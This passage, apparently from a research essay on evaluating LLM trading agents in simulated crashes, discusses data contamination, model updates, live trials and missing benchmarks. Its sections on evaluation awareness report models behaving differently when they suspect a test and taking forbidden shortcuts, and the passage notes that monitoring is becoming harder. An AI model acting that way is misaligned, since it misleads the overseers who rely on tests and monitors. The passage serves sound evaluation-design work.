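Hiding the dates doesn't reliably prevent this. In studies that Ren and colleagues review, models worked out concealed company names and dates from small clues, and telling them to ignore later knowledge had no effect. The usual practice of testing a system on later data than its designers used to build it offers no protection either if the model's own training data covers the test period. Xia and colleagues found that 50 of 80 trading studies reported testing this way.

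Researchers have trained models only on text published before a given year, which keeps later market events out of the training data, but customers don't use those models. Anyone testing a commercial model has to either wait for new events or invent companies and prices.

### When the result goes out of date

Invented crashes are usually modelled on real ones, so a test may cover only the kinds of crisis that have already happened. If every price path in the test recovers within a month, a 1% bound holds for short crashes but may not hold for a long decline. No crash on record has involved hundreds of thousands of language-model agents trading for retail customers, and their orders might move prices in ways that no historical path contains. Project Logos, which simulates a market of agents, could eventually generate paths with such movements.

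The designers can prepare for this distribution shift by varying the features of a crash independently: how fast prices fall, whether they jump overnight, whether all shares fall together, and whether quotes arrive late. They can also search for market paths that make an agent fail. This finds weaknesses quickly but can't estimate how often the agent fails, because the paths aren't a random sample.

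Ren and colleagues also point out that vendors update hosted models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, harness, prompt and settings that was tested. After an update, the firm would need to repeat at least the tests of vague instructions in stressed markets, since earlier research found that updates are especially likely to break requirements nobody wrote down.

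### What if the agent suspects a test?

A model may suspect that a scripted collapse in an invented company's shares is a test, and behave differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, but the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed.

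Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance substantially in opposite directions.

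A quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line about a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. But the added line reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, which could explain the apparent contradiction. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

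The worst case for the trading test is that stressed paths look more artificial than calm ones. The model would then be more suspicious when volatility was higher, and some of the 15 points would reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test. The designers could check this by running part of the test with a line stating that it measures obedience to the owner's limits. If that line changes the error rates much more on one kind of path than on the other, they can't use the original comparison.

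Searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion would help, but finding none wouldn't be reassuring. Monitors usually rely on an agent's actions and reasoning text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

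### Would small live trials teach more?

A live trial avoids several of these problems. An owner could put $500 in a separate account, forbid borrowing and let the agent trade for a few months. The model can't have read about next month's prices. Orders fill at real prices, messages arrive with real delays, and the instructions come from someone who knows what they meant. The agent also has less reason to suspect a test, but it may still not take events as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can mistake real people for part of a simulation.

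Live running also exposes failures that nobody thought to simulate. Qu and Chen ran six newer models for 18 trading days on live prices with simulated money. Two of the models, when working without a fixed procedure, left their portfolios unchanged in 17 of their 36 rounds because of errors rather than a decision to wait. One used up its allowed tool calls before writing a decision, and the other wrote its decision in an invalid format, so the harness kept the old portfolio.

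After the first week, both models seemed to have traded once and then stopped for good. In the second week the problem proved intermittent, and it disappeared after Qu and Chen changed how the harness handled failed decisions. An owner could easily mistake such a failure for patience in a quiet market, but in a crash it would leave a required sale undone.

Live trials are limited because researchers can't choose when a crash happens. A three-month trial may contain no stressed days, and if a crash comes, every account goes through the same one. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 between accounts, 1,000 accounts on a single price path provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five, independent runs. Even if no account misread an instruction, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 45%.

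A small account also can't show what happens when there aren't enough buyers for a large sell order. The test depends on comparing the same morning with calmer prices, and nobody can rerun a live morning. Small live trials are better than simulation for discovering how an agent fails in ordinary use, and an owner should start with one. But only simulation can provide enough separate crashes to measure how a crash affects the agent's interpretation of instructions.

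### What existing tests cover

Qu and Chen compared 13 trading benchmarks, including their own, on seven features such as trading costs, memory and live prices. The features did not include testing agents in a crash or checking whether they interpreted the client's wishes correctly. Two of the benchmarks they describe each come close to one of these. OpenPM converts risk mandates written in ordinary language into fixed constraints and reports whether the agent kept to them, but only over a single period. TraderBench puts agents in hostile market scenarios and scores the risks they take.

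The table sets these and the earlier studies against the conditions that the test would need:

| Condition | Closest existing test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An intended action fixed in advance | MintEval, for trading programs | Several readers and a record of their disagreements |
| Clear and vague wording of the same task | UnderSpecBench, for software operations | Trading instructions |
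| A mandate in ordinary language | OpenPM | A comparison of calm and stressed markets |
| Calm and crisis periods | PortBench | The same decision in both, and prices the model hasn't read about |
| Hostile market scenarios | TraderBench | A score for interpretation |
| Prices from after the model's training | LiveMACE and Qu and Chen's live trial | A crash |
| Pressure to meet a target | EconSafeBench | Pressure that comes from falling prices |
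| A session long enough for compaction | Studies of email, coding and office tasks | Trading instructions |
| A message that arrives mid-task | Interruption studies on websites and coding problems | A plain "stop" while an order is going out |
| The effect of suspecting a test | Hsu and Arnesen | Trading agents |
| One instruction on matched calm and stressed paths, scored on meaning | None | The whole comparison |
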